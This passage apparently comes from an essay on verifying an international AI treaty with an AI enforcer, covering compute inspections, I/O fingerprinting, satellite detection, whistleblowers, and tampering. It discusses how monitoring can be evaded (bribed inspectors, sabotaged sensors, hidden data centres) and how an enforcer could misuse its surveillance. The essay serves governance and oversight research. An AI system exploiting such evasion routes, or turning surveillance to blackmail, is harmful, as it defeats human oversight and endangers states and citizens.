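An AI enforcer could copy most of this. Laboratories could pay into a common fund, the enforcer could choose each laboratory's auditor at random, and a second team could repeat one test in five. The comparison isn't perfect, because measuring smoke from a chimney is easier than finding out whether a model could help someone make a virus.

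Extra inspections may achieve little if they are assigned at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that doubled the inspection rate at some factories through randomly assigned extra visits, but compliance rose only slightly. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections targeted by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

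If an enforcer relied on governments' tips to target its inspections, those governments could influence where inspectors went, so it should probably choose some visits at random while still targeting most of them.

### Watching AI chips

Scher and Thiergart point out that an enforcer's inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras in data centres, if states let them in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes physical inspection as ready to use, but says it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous.

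The enforcer would need devices on site to know what the chips do between visits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting one on every cable that connects a data centre's computers to the outside world. The device calculates a hash of the data passing through, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The enforcer receives only the fingerprints. Later it picks some at random, and the laboratory has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks the data without showing it to the enforcer.

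The enforcer doesn't have to check much of the traffic. If a laboratory misreports 0.1% of its records, the chance that 3,200 random checks catch at least one is

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

however many records there are. But if it needs to misreport only one record in 100,000, the same number of checks will catch it just 3% of the time.

The device is still a design. It also can't stop a laboratory from doing a forbidden training run and keeping the results inside the building, although Cankaya and colleagues are working on further taps between the chips.

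None of this helps with a data centre the enforcer doesn't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for verifying AI agreements and concludes that the search for hidden computing power will fail before other parts of the system. It measures the size of a site in H100s, which are common Nvidia AI chips.

| Size of site | Power | What a satellite might see |
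|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | About 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 H100s | About 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 H100s | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Satellites can find most sites in the first row if nobody has hidden them, but deliberate concealment could keep even larger sites from being found. This estimate comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may well be able to find smaller sites.

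The smaller sites can still break strict limits. In training, an H100 can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so 1,000 of them would take about a month to exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. To find such a site, an enforcer would have to rely heavily on records of who bought the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the others are probably traceable too, but perhaps a million are unaccounted for.

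An AI enforcer would also have to interpret what its devices report, since it learns about the world only through its inputs. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested how ten language models respond to a security certificate. The models had to decide how much to reveal about an invention, and the prompt told them they were running on secure hardware that would keep the invention secret. Every model revealed less after a failed hardware check, while a passed check led seven to reveal more and three to reveal less.

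An AI enforcer might treat a broken sensor as strong evidence of guilt and a working one as little evidence of innocence. Such caution after a failed check is sensible when a secret is at stake, but here it could let a rival do a lot of damage by sabotaging an innocent laboratory's sensor.

### Rewarding whistleblowers

Employees may know about a hidden data centre that nobody could recognise from satellite images. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes to be effective, while Baker and colleagues are less sure, partly because the people involved in a violation may be loyal.

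Suppose 20 people know about a secret training run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is 18%. If a reward raises each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report rises to 64%. In practice the decisions wouldn't be independent, since a violator would choose people who trusted one another and watch them closely.

The reward for whistleblowing would have to be large. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Someone who exposed a government's secret AI programme might lose their career, have to flee their country and possibly be killed, so they would also need asylum for themselves and their family.

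Rewards also encourage people to invent or cause violations. If the enforcer pays $10 million whenever its inspection confirms a report, an employee who invents a violation gains $1 million on average when the inspection has a 10% false positive rate, and $100,000 when the rate is 1%. An employee with access to the chips could also start a forbidden run and then report it. The enforcer could withhold payment from anyone who took part in the violation, but that would exclude some of the people who know most about it.

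A rival government could pay an employee on top of what the enforcer pays. The employee would look like an independent insider while giving the enforcer exactly what the rival wanted it to see. This would do no harm if the evidence was genuine and complete, but the enforcer still shouldn't count the employee's report and the rival's dossier as separate confirmations.

### Control of sensors and inspectors

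Whoever builds or maintains the enforcer's sensors could alter the evidence it receives. A company that makes a power meter could program it not to record certain loads. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which Ilhan and colleagues concluded that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Some kinds of tampering cannot be fixed after installation.

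Their own design tries to avoid needing a processor that both sides trust. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without computing, gives the laboratory a copy of everything the device sends to the inspecting side, so it can check that only fingerprints are leaving the building. The two sides also generate the device's random numbers together, so neither can use them to hide a message.

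Using different kinds of sensors would help too. A laboratory would have to fake consistent readings from the network tap, the power meter and the camera. Baker and colleagues think each of their six layers could eventually provide largely independent evidence, but the evidence would no longer be independent if one contractor maintained all the equipment.

A rival may be able to bribe inspectors even if it can't bribe the enforcer. Suppose it secretly controls one in ten of the 99%-accurate inspections, and those inspectors always report a breach. The enforcer knows how common this is but not which inspectors are corrupt. The overall false-positive rate rises from 1% to 10.9%, which lowers the likelihood ratio of a reported breach from 99 to about 9. The rival can then go back to sending many weak alarms, and wrongful interventions return to almost 5% of cases. If the rival controlled only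 one inspection in 50, wrongful interventions would occur in about 2.4% of cases.

An enforcer could make bribery harder by assigning inspectors at the last minute and having a second team repeat some of their work, as in Gujarat. Choosing teams from rival countries would make it less likely that one government controlled both.

### States that won't let inspectors in

UN inspectors could test the claims about Iraq only because Iraq let them in. Powerful states can refuse inspections for longer. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) opens with the American and Soviet negotiations in early 1963 over a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. They couldn't agree, and the treaty they signed that August left underground tests legal.

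An agreement could treat a state's refusal to be inspected as a sign of guilt. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear agreements already allow this presumption, and that a treaty could make refusal itself a violation. That would work best if inspections revealed few secrets, since innocent states would then have little reason to refuse.

If states don't trust any of the monitoring devices, they have two alternatives, both with major drawbacks. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that they could show inspectors everything their chips are doing, or turn the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they are off. Checking that a chip has no power is easy and reveals nothing about its past work, but the state loses the use of the chip.

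Rival powers may be more willing to negotiate than these problems suggest. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a joint study by researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere of what the two countries could verify about each other's AI. But researchers can reach agreement much more easily than governments can.

### The power that comes with surveillance

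An enforcer that could see every computation would know companies' trade secrets, governments' military plans and a great deal about private citizens. It might use this knowledge only to enforce its rules, but anyone who stole the data or took control of the enforcer could use the information for blackmail. One commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* hoped that an AI could be trusted not to use its surveillance for other purposes. States would have to trust the enforcer in this way before they let it watch them.

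One way to limit this power is to collect less information. Scher and Thiergart describe a method that doesn't require anyone to read a laboratory's code. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128 and restrict the connections between groups. Each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. The enforcer would need to know only that the restrictions were still in place.

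Baker and colleagues also recommend limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action taken through the monitoring equipment. Requiring approval would make abuse harder, but it would also give each party a chance to protect its allies by refusing. Having a separate body do the monitoring would also help, as long as it gave the enforcer only evidence of possible violations. The enforcer would then depend on that body's choice of evidence, so someone would need to audit a random sample of what it didn't pass on.

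The amount of surveillance also depends on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to build a model with the same dangerous abilities, so the limit would have to fall over time. The enforcer would then have to watch many more buildings, even if its mandate stayed the same. If states refused to allow that, some violations would happen in buildings too small for it to watch.
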